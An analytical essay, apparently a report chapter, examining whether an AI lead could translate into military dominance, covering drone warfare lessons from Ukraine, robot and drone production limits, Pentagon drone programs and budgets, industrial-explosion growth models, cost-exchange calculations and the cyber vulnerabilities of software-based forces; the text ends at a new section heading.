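*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, studied wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected the common claims that drones favor attackers, help weak states catch up with strong ones, and remove close combat from the battlefield. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming and need support from other forces. A side can do well with drones or against them if it masters this contest, but suffers badly if it neglects it.

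The paper appeared just as the war in Ukraine began to test its argument, and the early months fit it well. Ukraine's large Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed Russian columns in the first weeks, then mostly disappeared from the front once Russia had organized its air defenses. The war has also weakened the claim that drones favor attackers. Troops moving in the open within about 20 kilometers of the front are now very likely to be seen and hit, which hurts the attacker most. Russia took less than one percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

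The other two claims look better than they did in 2022. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine hold off the much larger Russia, though foreign money and weapons also helped, and Russia soon copied many of Ukraine's ideas. Close combat still happens, but it is less common. In January, DroneXL (2026) relayed a Ukrainian claim that drones now destroy 80 percent of enemy targets. Ukraine verifies strikes from video, which drones record automatically and artillery does not, so the method probably favors drones. It also leaves out the role of mines when a minefield stops a tank and a drone then destroys it. Still, no plausible correction would make drones a minor weapon.

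Calcara and co-authors were writing mainly about larger and more expensive aircraft. The contest between hiding and finding continues, but an army that loses a $500 drone can send another a minute later. According to ScienceBlog's summary, RAND researchers argued in January 2026 that the larger force might now also be the cheaper one, because autonomous machines need no pilot training or life support. Previously, a side that relied on numbers had to spend more overall to make up for its lower quality. The Calcara paper's claim that drones need support from other forces has held up better, since Ukraine and Russia both still use artillery, mines and infantry.

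In the 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed large numbers of Armenian armored vehicles and guns. The paper attributes this partly to a mismatch between the drones and Armenia's air defenses, which were old and unsuited to stopping them. A state that hoped to turn a long lead in AI into military dominance would have to create a similar mismatch against a major power, and exploit it before that power found a way to counter it. The war in Ukraine is a poor guide to how that would go, because Russia and Ukraine use similar machines and copy each other's improvements, often within months.

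## How fast robot forces could be designed and produced

A trained AI model is a file, so a laboratory with a model that can fly a drone can copy it onto every computer it owns at almost no cost. But every new drone needs its own motors, battery and warhead, and someone has to assemble them. A state that wanted to overwhelm a major power with robots would therefore depend on its factories as well as its AI.

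Aschenbrenner expects billions of drones. At about $500 each, the price of a simple Ukrainian attack drone, a billion would cost $500 billion, or about a third of the $1.45 trillion that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027. A great power could afford that, but producing the drones would be harder. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025. At that rate, making a billion would take more than 60 years, though output has been doubling about every 33 months.

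### From a finished design to a fielded force

Producing a robot force first requires factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could be built in 6 to 9 months with unlimited spending, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car factory in 6 to 10 months. Small drones need less preparation, as Ukrainians showed when they began building them in workshops.

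Wartime production gives some idea of how fast output can grow. American and European production of artillery shells grew by about 70 percent a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American production of fighter aircraft in the Second World War multiplied by 2.8 each year. A country that starts out making a million drones a year would be making about 5 million a year after three years of growth at the shell rate, or 22 million at the fighter rate.

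The finished machines also need testing in bad weather and under jamming, and the force needs people who can repair, arm and command them. AI can shorten some of this through simulation, but units still have to practice together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon announced the command in September 2026 and hopes to establish it in October 2027. The services are also creating new job specialties for autonomous warfare. So even a rich military with strong political support expects to need about a year just to set up the headquarters.

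### Who controls the parts

Drone motors use strong magnets that contain rare-earth metals. The International Energy Agency estimates that China made 94 percent of these magnets in 2024 and more than three-quarters of the world's batteries. China has used this position to restrict supplies. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and a magnet shortage soon halted a Ford plant in Chicago for a week.

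The quantities of parts involved are small, though. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If a small attack drone carries a 0.2 kilowatt-hour battery, a million drones need one ten-thousandth of that output. A government with a few years' warning could stockpile parts for millions of drones or pay for its own plants. China's control of parts is most damaging to a rival that has to expand suddenly.

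Chips are less of an obstacle than one might expect, because AI for drones can run on small computers. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that Ukraine's forces use AI models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about one-fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 data-center chip. American export controls concentrate on the large chips used to train AI. Russia's V2U drone also uses a small Nvidia computer, so a lead in data centers evidently doesn't keep AI out of a rival's drones.

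Humanoids have their own bottleneck in reducers, the precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, one for each joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. This limit should rise, because Chinese companies are expanding quickly and undercutting the established Japanese manufacturers.

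Explosives production depends on old plants. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and the Army ordered a new plant in Kentucky in late 2024 that is due to open around 2028. If each drone carries 2 kilograms of explosive, a million drones need 2,000 tonnes, roughly the amount in 185,000 artillery shells. A large country could manage that, but a billion drones would need 2 million tonnes.

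| Country | Attack drones | Batteries and magnets | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No official figure | Over three-quarters of batteries and 94% of rare-earth magnets in 2024 | About four-fifths of world shipments in 2025 |
| United States | 13,440 delivered in five months under its main program for small drones | Small shares of world output | A few hundred in 2025 |
| Ukraine | Planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 | Depends heavily on Chinese supplies | No significant output |
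| Russia | 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024, by President Vladimir Putin's count | Depends heavily on Chinese supplies | Prototypes |

The table mixes plans, deliveries and official claims, so only large differences between its figures are meaningful. The most important missing figure is China's military output. Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company, reportedly received an order to deliver nearly a million attack drones by 2026, but no official has confirmed it. Chinese companies already supply parts to both sides in Ukraine, so Chinese industry could probably support a very large drone force, whether or not the army has bought one yet.

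### What American programs promised and delivered

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator initiative, which was supposed to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to counter China. By 2025 it had no permanent place in the department and no consistent funding, according to Defense One (2026), and Congress was complaining about the lack of progress. DroneXL (2026) reports that the initiative struggled to meet its targets and that The Wall Street Journal uncovered a series of test failures. Late in 2025 the Pentagon dissolved it and moved its work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

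The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Some of that increase is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request, which the official put at $53.6 billion, brings together all of the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and upkeep. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown:

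| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Less than a third of the money would buy robots, and Congress has not approved most of the total. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains that nearly all of this spending, labeled the Drone Dominance initiative, depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. In October Hegseth asked for about $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio notes that the budget documents don't establish whether this is the same money, though the similar totals suggest that much of it is.

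The bill is in serious trouble. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, thinks Congress is "out of time" to pass one, as Beinart (2026) reported on November 23 in *Coons*. The money to start the new command would come from the same bill, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. The Pentagon's fallback is to cut expensive conventional weapons to protect funding for drones, as Smith (2026) reported in June in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. Senators whose states build those weapons would fight the cuts.

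Orders have gone better than Replicator did, but deliveries are late. The Drone Dominance Program buys drones from the winners of competitions called Gauntlets, and it wanted the winners of the first one to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that after more than five months they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320, and only three of eleven companies had finished. Ukraine's 2025 plan called for about as many drones every day as these companies had delivered in total. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, since American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. The program's managers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would encourage companies to build new parts factories.

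The drones' performance improved much faster than their supply. In the first Gauntlet of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometers. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that about half a year later, all 11 models tested at long range in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometers. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the latest winners and more than 200,000 over the whole program by 2027.

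Larger totals can include few attack drones. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 "combat-ready unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" to its forces in the Middle East during 2026, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones, and only about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

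### What the machines cost

| Machine | Approximate unit price |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drone | $500 |
| American small drone | $2,900 |
| LUCAS, an American long-range attack drone | $35,000 |
| Cheapest four-legged robots from China | $1,600 |
| Unitree R1, a small Chinese civilian humanoid | $5,900 |

The American figure of $2,900 comes from dividing the Army's planned spending of $1 billion by the roughly 340,000 drones it expects to get. Roblin thinks American companies are approaching Russian and Ukrainian prices, so the figure may fall. At $2,900 each, the $16.9 billion request for uncrewed systems would pay for nearly 6 million small drones, but much of that money will go to larger machines such as LUCAS. The United States sent its first LUCAS squadron to the Middle East in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems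 to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

The civilian robots are cheap partly because they don't have to survive mud or jamming. None of these prices includes the operators, spare parts and radio equipment that a unit needs.

### How much time faster design saves

Suppose a new weapon takes 60 months, with 24 for design and then 36 for building, testing and training. If AI made design ten times faster, design would take 2.4 months and the whole program would take 38.4. Even if design were instant, the other work would still take 36 months.

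Now suppose the leader gets this AI 12 months before its rival, and both start the program on the same day. The leader fields the weapon in month 38.4. The rival does half the design work the slow way in the first 12 months, then gets equally good AI, finishes the other half in 1.2 months, and fields the weapon in month 49.2. The leader's 12-month lead in AI gives it a lead of just under 11 months in the field. But before the leader fields the weapon, the rival has more than three years to notice what is happening and prepare a defense, so the lead in AI would not by itself put the weapon in the field before the rival could respond.

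The example suits large, complicated weapons better than small drones. Neros, the fastest American company in the first Gauntlet, delivered 2,400 drones about four months after the competition ended. With cycles that short, a year's lead could cover several generations of drones. But a rival that captures a few small drones can copy them quickly.

To complete the five-year program within the 12-month lead, the leader would have to do the building, testing and training in 9.6 months instead of 36, nearly four times as fast. So the case for dominance depends on AI speeding up industry as well as engineering.

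### Factories that build factories

The strongest reply to the lead-time calculation is that AI will shorten lead times. If robots can do every job in a robot factory, and in the mines and power stations that supply it, then doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call this growth an industrial explosion. It requires no new inventions or additional human workers.

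In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. AI first tells each human worker what to do and how to do it better. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories can reproduce themselves. In the last phase, machines build things atom by atom, which nobody can yet do on a useful scale. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that physical output could eventually double every week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

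Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, bases a more realistic estimate on government input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry uses. He sets the cost of labor to zero and calculates how quickly all the machines and buildings in the economy could reproduce themselves. Binder (2026) concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with existing methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a later part of the series, gives a central estimate of 1 to 2 per year for the maximum growth rate, which means a doubling time of four to eight months (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the rate). Part of the extra speed comes from old production methods that use a lot of labor and little machinery, which become attractive again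 once labor is free.

Whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage depends on the doubling time and the length of its lead. If two countries have industries of equal size that double every *T* months once they start growing, but one starts *L* months earlier, its industry stays 2^(*L*/*T*) times as large as the other's.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a 12-month lead |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times |
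| 12 months | 2 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times |
| 4 months | 8 times |

China would start with a larger industrial base, since its manufacturing output is more than one and a half times that of the United States by value. With a doubling time of 12 months, a 12-month American lead in automation would leave the United States only slightly ahead. With a doubling time of four months, the same lead would put it about five times ahead, and with weekly doubling even a short lead would be overwhelming. If China led in automation instead, it would be growing from the larger base. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. That seems quite possible, given how much of the world's supply of magnets and batteries comes from China.

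### What the industrial explosion assumes

The argument assumes that AI and robots can do all the work. If people still have to do a tenth of it, the economy can grow much faster than today, but a shortage of people eventually slows that growth. The argument also assumes that owners put nearly all the output into more machines. A drone adds nothing to the next round of growth, so a government that wants the largest possible force should build factories first and weapons last, which would leave it with few weapons in the early years.

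The economy would also have to expand the industries that make machinery before it could grow at anything like the maximum rate, because it currently produces a lot of consumer goods and comparatively few machine tools. Mines, power lines and building permits could slow it too. In Moorhouse's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Forethought, 2026), Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, and argues that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back. A forum user who reposted the interview objected that Binder shows that such an explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood." The objection seems right, because input-output tables can show how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when anyone will be able to automate it.

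### What factory robots do today

Industrial robots have been common for decades without leading to the rapid production of robot forces. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers make about 570,000 robotic arms a year and that production is doubling only every eight years. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most arms repeat a fixed movement at a fixed station, and people do the jobs that vary, such as threading a cable through a car door.

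Humanoids are supposed to take over those jobs. In an eleven-month trial that ended in 2025, robots from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robots did real work, but only on one task. Denain and Rivière find that most humanoids still can't do much that is useful and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production reached about 16,000 in 2025 and has been doubling every six months, but they consider this trend unreliable because production started from almost nothing. Agility Robotics designed its Oregon factory to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but they estimate that it makes between 150 and 500.

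They also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people. If a humanoid worked as fast as a person and for three times as many hours, about 4 million could replace them all. Building that many would take one to three years of the world's output at the lower rates, and other industries and countries would want robots too. On these figures, self-reproducing factories would arrive in the 2030s at the earliest.

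The estimate could be too slow because it leaves out robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion. AI has improved at hacking and mathematics much faster than most people expected, and robotics might do the same. *Against racing to AGI* is more cautious. It argues that slow progress in robotics is a reason to doubt a rapid build-up of weapons, at least in the short term, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. For a lead measured in months, the evidence better supports the cautious view. That view would be much weaker if a factory began making robots with hardly any people.

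### New software for machines already in the field

A state could avoid most of these delays by updating the software on robots it already has. The AI models on Ukraine's drones are small enough to send almost anywhere. One with 10 million parameters, stored at one byte each, is 10 megabytes and would take eight seconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second satellite link. A depot could load it onto thousands of stored drones in days, with no new motors or magnets.

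Updating the software of existing robot forces is probably the most realistic way to turn a short lead in AI into a military advantage. An update that tripled the hit rate of a million drones would be worth as much as building 2 million more. It could also arrive without warning, because satellites can't photograph new software as they can a new factory.

The hardware limits what an update can do. The cheapest drones have no computer powerful enough to run an image-recognition model, and software can't give a robot a better camera or a bigger battery. Engineers still have to test each update, since a mistake reaches every machine at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours. An opponent who broke into the update system could deliberately disable a robot army in the same way.

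The gain from an update also depends on how many robots a state already owns. Tripling the effectiveness of 100,000 drones would be equivalent to having 300,000, which is still far fewer than Ukraine or Russia uses in a year. A country with the best AI but few robots would therefore gain less from an update than a country with slightly worse AI and millions of robots in storage.

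## Why governments want these weapons

Governments have more ordinary reasons than dominance to buy robots and hacking tools, so a government could build most of the force that the dominance argument describes without deciding to seek dominance. Ukrainian officials' stated reason is keeping soldiers alive. American documents stress speed and the output of rival factories, while Chinese military writers want the initiative in future wars. Russian officials explain less, though in June 2025 Putin called for the quick formation of a separate branch for uncrewed systems. Moscow also claims that AI-enhanced drones have radically changed strategy. *How Will Emerging Technological Revolutions Including Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Autonomous Systems*, by a staff-college student in Britain, describes that claim as an overstatement meant partly to attract trading partners.

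### Fewer casualties

Robots can take soldiers' place on dangerous missions. In August 2024, Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to raid the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. When Ukraine returned in July 2026, it sent no soldiers and used a robot boat to land an armed ground robot. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) also describes the rescue of a soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed the first six robots sent to fetch him, but the seventh brought him back alive. If each robot cost as much as the Droid, the six losses came to $60,000 to $180,000, less than the 15 million hryvnias (roughly $350,000) that Ukraine pays the family of a soldier killed in action.

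Wars also become politically easier to fight when fewer soldiers die, so critics worry that leaders may start more of them. Zhang Long, a military writer, conceded in the Chinese navy's official newspaper that AI may lower the threshold of war, according to a translation published alongside Zhao and Su (2024), *Dominating the Battlefield*. An army whose robots cut its casualties by 30 percent, the most that Ukraine's General Staff claims, would still lose more people overall if its government went to war 43 percent more often. An enemy that can't hurt a robot army's soldiers may also attack its civilians instead. These concerns apply to a great power choosing whether to fight, but they give Ukraine no reason to hold back, since Russia invaded it.

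### Too few recruits

By February 2026, Ukrainian front-line units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front. About 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and around 2 million men were evading mobilization. Robots fill part of the gap. Bidochko reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and, a year later, 300 tons in a month. Soldiers carrying 30 kilograms each would need 10,000 trips on foot to move those 300 tons.

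Combat still makes up only 2 percent of the brigade's robot tasks, but Fedorov, the former minister, wants to increase that share. One of his goals is to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Zelensky had already announced such a capture in April, so Fedorov presumably has something more demanding in mind.

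Outside Ukraine, a shortage of soldiers is a weaker motive. In *Achtung—Swarm!* (2025), Major John Bolen of the US Army cites recruiting shortfalls as a reason to build large drone units, but the Army met its 2025 recruiting goal four months early. China has about 2 million active troops.

### Faster decisions

A missile launcher may come out of hiding for only a few minutes. Zhao and Su argue that a drone able to decide for itself can attack at once, without consulting a distant headquarters. American officials want speed at every level. Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, in a January 2026 memorandum. It declares that "speed wins" and includes a project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years."

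AI has already sped up target selection in exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 people in an American corps, using the Maven software, could match a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The pursuit of speed also creates pressure to remove human approval. Suppose a launcher stays in view for 20 minutes. Analysts need 10 minutes to identify it, a commander needs 5 to approve the attack, and the drone takes 15 to get there, so it arrives 10 minutes late. If AI cuts the analysis to 1 minute, the drone is still 1 minute late. If the approval step is also removed, it arrives with 4 minutes to spare.

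But a fast system leaves people little time to catch its mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three allied airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew had to decide almost immediately whether to trust that classification. Hegseth accepts more danger of this kind in his memorandum, which says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" but doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk.

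### "Intelligentized" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has made AI central to its theory of war. Its writers describe warfare progressing from mechanized (tanks and aircraft) to "informatized" (networks and precision weapons) and then to "intelligentized" (AI). The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* explains that China's National Defense University revised its main strategy textbook in 2020 partly to reflect this last shift.

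CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 and found that most did not explicitly define intelligent warfare. According to Iida (2022), writing for the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, its two main features are that AI and human officers share the work of command, and that uncrewed systems do most of the fighting while people withdraw from the front. A more recent Chinese text, which The Washington Times (2026) quotes from an American translation, calls "intelligentized aerial combat" the inevitable future of air warfare and expects uncrewed systems to lead it.

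Zhao and Su describe how such an attack might work. Aircraft or artillery scatter tiny drones deep in enemy territory. The drones compare what they sense with stored data, find their own way to a command post, and explode inside it. As evidence, the article cites a palm-sized robot called "Killer Bee," supposedly displayed at a United Nations conference in November 2017. The description closely matches *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons showed at that conference. Official Chinese writing is good evidence of what the PLA wants, but much weaker evidence of what anyone can build.

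AI weapons may appeal to the PLA partly because it has not fought a major war since 1979. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around this lack of combat experience, and that doing so may hide problems in training and in cooperation between services. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 gives uncrewed and intelligent warfare new prominence, but Tang notes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that it also repeats old reforms, a sign that earlier attempts fell short.

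### Cheap weapons against expensive ones

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers on their airfields. Ukraine claimed $7 billion in damage. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 of them, roughly half the number Ukraine claimed. Even by that estimate, the damage far exceeded the cost of the drones, which was perhaps a few thousand dollars each. China may hope to do something similar at sea. Gupta and Reddie describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

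A March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, makes a mathematical case for quantity, which McCauley (2026) summarizes in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. It uses Lanchester's square law, a simple model of two forces firing at each other. If *A* and *B* are the numbers on each side, and each unit destroys enemies at a rate *a* or *b*, then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

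It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle, so the first side wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*². A side with twice as many units can therefore match an enemy whose units are each four times as effective. But the model assumes that every unit keeps firing until the enemy destroys it. An attack drone that blows itself up can attack only once, so doubling the number of such drones roughly doubles their effect instead of quadrupling it.

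Cost may favor the attacker even without the square law. Suppose Russia sends 100 Shahed attack drones at Ukraine's power grid. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS estimated in 2025 that a Shahed costs about $35,000 and that fewer than 10 percent hit their targets, so the raid costs about $3.5 million and at most about 10 drones get through. A large transformer cost $2 million to $7.5 million in 2010, according to the US Department of Energy. If one in five of the drones that get through destroys a $5 million transformer, the raid does up to about $10 million of damage.

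The defender also pays for interceptors. The latest type of Patriot missile costs about $4 million, according to the US Army's 2025 budget. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, according to press reports. The table is based on the assumption that it takes three Stings to bring down each Shahed.

| Defense | Drones that get through | Cost of interceptors | Damage | Defender's loss per attacker's dollar |
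|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile per kill | 10 | $360 million | $10 million | $106 |
| Three interceptor drones per kill | 10 | $0.7 million | $10 million | $3.05 |
| Three interceptor drones per kill | 2 | $0.7 million | $2 million | $0.78 |

With Patriots the defender loses the exchange even if nothing gets through, because each missile costs more than 100 times as much as its target. Replacing them with drones removes most of the loss, but the attacker still comes out ahead until the defense also stops more drones. In general, the attacker gains if

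*c* < (1 − *p*)*k* + *pv*,

where *c* is the cost of an attacking drone, *p* the share that gets through, *k* the cost of each interception and *v* the average damage from each drone that arrives. With cheap interceptors, the result reverses when *p* falls below about 2.8 percent. It also reverses at 10 percent if the average damage falls below about $280,000, which decoys or concrete shelters might achieve.

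The calculation leaves out radars, crews and the harm to people who lose electricity. The number of missiles available may also matter more than their price. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of these Patriot missiles in 2025, so 90 would be 15 percent of a year's output. Inexpensive drones therefore give an attacker an advantage that is easily lost, and a state planning to dominate a rival with them would have to assume that the rival won't get inexpensive interceptors.

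### Attacks a government can deny

Deniability lets a government hurt an opponent without obliging the opponent to retaliate. Radar can trace a missile to its launch point, but hackers can obscure the origin of an attack by routing it through computers in several countries. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted to Stuxnet. AI agents built from public software may leave even fewer clues, as in the attack on Taiwan for which nobody publicly named a culprit.

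Deniability tends not to last. The program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false traces pointing to North Korea, but researchers recognized them as fake, and American prosecutors charged Russian military officers two years later. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack within eight months.

Deniability is also of little use to a state that wants dominance. A threat works only if the victim knows who is making it, and if a state hacks radars an hour before its invasion fleet arrives, the victim will know who did it. The desire for deniability explains years of sabotage and spying better than it explains preparation for a decisive attack.

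### Fear of falling behind

The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July memorandum, justifies a rapid build-up by saying that America's adversaries make "millions of cheap drones each year." In it, Hegseth ordered attack drones for every Army squad by the end of fiscal 2026, Breaking Defense reported. A year later, the Department of War's memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) repeats the claim about adversaries' production almost word for word, with no newer figure.

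Chinese writers, in turn, point to the United States. Colonel Liu Xiaoguang cites American plans for AI and uncrewed systems as part of the background to intelligent warfare. According to the South China Morning Post, PLA Daily argued after the war with Iran that the fighting had proved the strategic value of military AI and that its rapid adoption was "inevitable."

The case for building military robots is hard to resist because a state that neglects them may lose a war, which is far worse than wasting money on robots it turns out not to need. If losing would be 100 times as bad as spending the money, a 1 percent chance that the program prevents defeat is enough to justify it.

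But this reasoning can justify almost any weapon, and the people who estimate the danger often want the weapon. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but by 1961 it had deployed about four. The present fear is better founded for small drones, which Russia and Ukraine use by the million. There is no comparable evidence that any state is close to having a weapon that would defeat a great power outright.

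### Companies and offices

New weapons also create jobs, budgets and customers. The June 2026 memorandum gives the new manager for uncrewed systems power over budgets throughout the department and exempts the manager's programs from hiring freezes and staff cuts. Under the January strategy, military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which gives officers a good reason to include AI even when they doubt it would help.

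Companies gain too. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes how large the orders are. Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Hegseth was at SpaceX when he announced the push to adopt AI, and that the plans include putting the Grok model on military networks. Elon Musk controls both SpaceX and Grok's developer.

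But commercial interest doesn't always favor a national lead, because the industry that profits from an arms race at home can also profit from supplying the other side. According to Gupta and Reddie, the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would drop a set of export controls, which it called a burden on industry. That December the administration let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

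Established interests also resist these weapons. Hegseth has complained of the bureaucracy's "instinctive risk-aversion" (Air University, 2025), and the makers of ships and aircraft have far more money at stake than drone companies do. If lobbying alone decided what governments buy, they would probably choose the older weapons. Institutional interest explains why a program survives disappointing results better than it explains why the program began.

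### How cyber-weapons and robots could work together

A cyber-attack can paralyze an air-defense network, but it can't occupy the base that the network protects, and the defenders will eventually repair the damage. Robots can enter the base, but the air defenses would shoot down many of them on the way unless a cyber-attack had disabled the network first. A planner who expects to have both weapons will therefore value them more than the sum of their separate effects.

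The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh shows the same sequence with older tools. Bolen writes that Azerbaijan flew remotely piloted biplanes toward Armenian positions so that air-defense crews would switch on their radars and fire, then destroyed the exposed systems with drones. By this account, Armenia lost half its air defenses and 40 percent of its artillery in 15 minutes, and Azerbaijani troops then broke through. Azerbaijan disabled the defenses with explosives, so the damage lasted, and it took the ground with human soldiers.

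The timing is much tighter with a cyber-attack. If hackers blind a radar network for half an hour, attack drones flying at 180 kilometers an hour can cover 90 kilometers before the network recovers. But ground robots are far slower. Bidochko describes one that took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier, traveling about 12 kilometers each way. At that speed, it would advance about one kilometer during the blackout. Ground robots would therefore have to be close to their targets before the attack began, and the enemy might see them there.

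RSIS's *The Future of Digital Warfare* (2022) observes that modern militaries have struggled to align cyber operations with conventional force. Robots are also currently weaker than cyber-weapons, as Ukraine's failed attack with 28 of them showed. In the near term, combining the two looks more useful for destroying targets than for holding territory.

### What a force built on software exposes

Every robot that replaces a soldier gives enemy hackers another target. The staff-college article on emerging technology warns that a cyber-attack could make robots useless or turn them against their own side. RSIS expects opponents to corrupt the data and algorithms that military AI depends on. In 2009, American officers discovered that militants in Iraq had been using $26 software to watch video from Predator drones, because the link was unencrypted.

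A robot army can also fail without an enemy attack. On July 24, 2025, a software fault shut down the Starlink satellite network for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said Starlink was down along the entire front.

Shared software makes such failures much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that disables every robot running a given program. If the whole force uses one program, there is a 5 percent chance of losing everything. If the force is divided equally among four unrelated programs, each with the same risk, the average loss is still 5 percent, but the chance of losing the whole force falls to about 1 in 160,000. However, the chance of losing at least a quarter of it rises to 18.5 percent, and the military has to maintain four programs. Real programs also often share components, which makes their failures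 less independent.

Governments know about the danger. The June 2026 memorandum orders officials to harden supply chains for uncrewed systems "against infiltration." But the January strategy calls for using the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Frequent updates fix old flaws but also introduce new ones, which testers will have little time to find.

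Owners can reduce the risk of hacking by making robots accept fewer outside commands. A drone that ignores all messages after launch is very hard to hack in flight, but its owner can't call it back.

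## How one side's weapons drive the other's

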